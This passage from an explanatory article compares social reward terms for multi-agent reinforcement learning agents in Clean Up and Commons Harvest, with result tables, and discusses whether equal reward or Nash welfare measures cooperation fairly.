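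The formulas help explain the split. In groups of three, the selected weight for benevolence was only 0.01. With an illustrative γλ of 0.96, each apple another agent eats adds 0.125 to the cleaner's reward over time. The two eaters collected 1,010 apples per episode, so the cleaner gained about 126 without eating any. If it left the river for long, the apples would stop growing and it would lose most of this reward. The eaters incur no penalty for being ahead.

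Inequity aversion penalizes eaters for getting more reward than the other agents. A cleaner with α at or near zero gains nothing from the eaters' apples, so it has a reason to leave the river and eat.

Mohamed and colleagues also reduced the inequality by putting benevolence into the update weight and using estimated rewards. Groups of five agents then collected 1,286 apples, and the poorest agent got 83. However, the two poorest still did 89% of the cleaning. Changing where the social term enters the algorithm can therefore distribute apples more evenly while leaving most of the cleaning to a few agents.

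### Where an even division costs more

The cost of an even division varies greatly with group size. These are the average returns in Clean Up, from the richest agent to the poorest:

| Agents | Benevolence with true rewards | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 585, 425, 0 | 361, 243, 216 |
| 7 | 568, 555, 545, 541, 401, 0, 0 | 178, 166, 162, 155, 150, 142, 116 |

(The inequity-averse agents saw true rewards in the groups of three and used estimates without the look-ahead in the groups of seven.)

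Inequity aversion reduced the harvest by 19% with three agents and by 59% with seven, from 2,609 apples to 1,069. Five of the seven benevolent agents each collected more than twice as many apples as the richest inequity-averse agent, while the other two got nothing. Benevolence does better on total harvest and the typical agent's return, but inequity aversion scores higher on Nash welfare, 151 to 80, because that measure gives so much weight to the agents with nothing.

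Inequity aversion does worse still in Commons Harvest:

| Social term | Information about others | Collective return | Poorest agent | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (plain PPO) | – | 211 | 28 | 30 |
| benevolence | true rewards | 657 | 0.6 | 6 |
| linear social value orientation | true rewards | 744 | 3 | 27 |
| inequity aversion | true rewards | −1,935 | −771 | 0.2 |
| inequity aversion | estimates and look-ahead | 271 | 0.3 | 15 |

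Benevolence tripled the harvest, but one agent collected about 560 of the 657 apples. The others had presumably learned to leave apples for other agents, and this agent took advantage of that. Inequity aversion did not lead to an equal division, even with estimates and the look-ahead.

When agents saw only a small part of the map in Clean Up, benevolent agents with true rewards collected about 1,900 apples, far more than inequity-averse agents, but the poorest benevolent agent again got none. In Escape Room, benevolence with true rewards produced the same total and unequal split as inequity aversion.

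### Is equal reward the right test?

The agents in these games are programs, and an apple is a number added to an agent's reward, so there is no obvious reason to care how many apples each agent gets. If one company owns all the agents, it may care only about the total. Similarly, drivers benefit from shorter queues at traffic lights however the rewards are divided among the controllers. Specialization can also be efficient, since an agent that always cleans spends no time walking to the field.

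If the owner can redistribute the apples afterwards, the more productive group could leave everyone better off. Its 1,530 apples split five ways would be 306 each, compared with 271 each from the group that shared the work. By this reasoning, a designer should maximize the total first and divide it later.

This argument depends on being able to redistribute rewards. If the agents act for different people, the person whose agent cleans the river gets nothing unless somebody compensates them, and none of these games includes a way to do that. A benevolent agent may receive high reward for cleaning, but that doesn't compensate its owner, because the designer chose the reward function. The owner might reasonably withdraw the agent, and the other agents would then lose their clean river.

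An even division can also show that agents are adaptable. McKee and colleagues found that altruistic specialists kept to their roles even when the group's composition changed radically. Suppose a population of 30 contains six agents that eat and 24 that only work for others. If groups of five are drawn at random, about 30% of them will contain no eater and earn nothing. A population in which every agent can both clean and eat avoids this problem, so even someone who cares only about total reward has a reason to value an even division in Clean Up.

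Agents can earn equal rewards without cooperating. The selfish agents in HarvestPatch scored 0.90 on equality while failing to sustain their orchard, and altruists who produced far more scored 0.29. Nash welfare is a better measure because it also rises with production, but it can be misleading too. In Commons Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues got the highest Nash welfare, 42, from agents whose social term only rescaled their own reward and took no account of other agents. When they selected settings by Nash welfare in that game, several kinds of agent harvested no more than plain PPO agents.

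Equality of reward also does not measure how work is divided. Two agents can eat the same number of apples while one of them does all the cleaning. In these games that is harmless, because an agent that cleans loses nothing except the apples it misses. If cleaning also used up fuel or caused wear, the arrangement would be unfair despite the equal apples. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* includes a measure of equal cleaning that would detect this unfairness, but it also penalizes useful specialization.

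A weaker requirement than equality is that cooperation should not leave the poorest agent worse off than it would be among selfish agents. In Clean Up with five agents, the poorest plain PPO agent got 5 apples. The poorest agent got 252 with inequity aversion, estimates and the look-ahead, and 0 with benevolence and true rewards, so only the inequity-averse group meets the requirement. With seven agents, inequity aversion with estimates also meets it, since the poorest agent got 116 apples compared with 5 under plain PPO, although the group produces less than half as much as with benevolence. In Commons Harvest, the poorest plain PPO agent got 28, and no social term that used information about others raised the harvest appreciably without pushing the poorest agent well below that.
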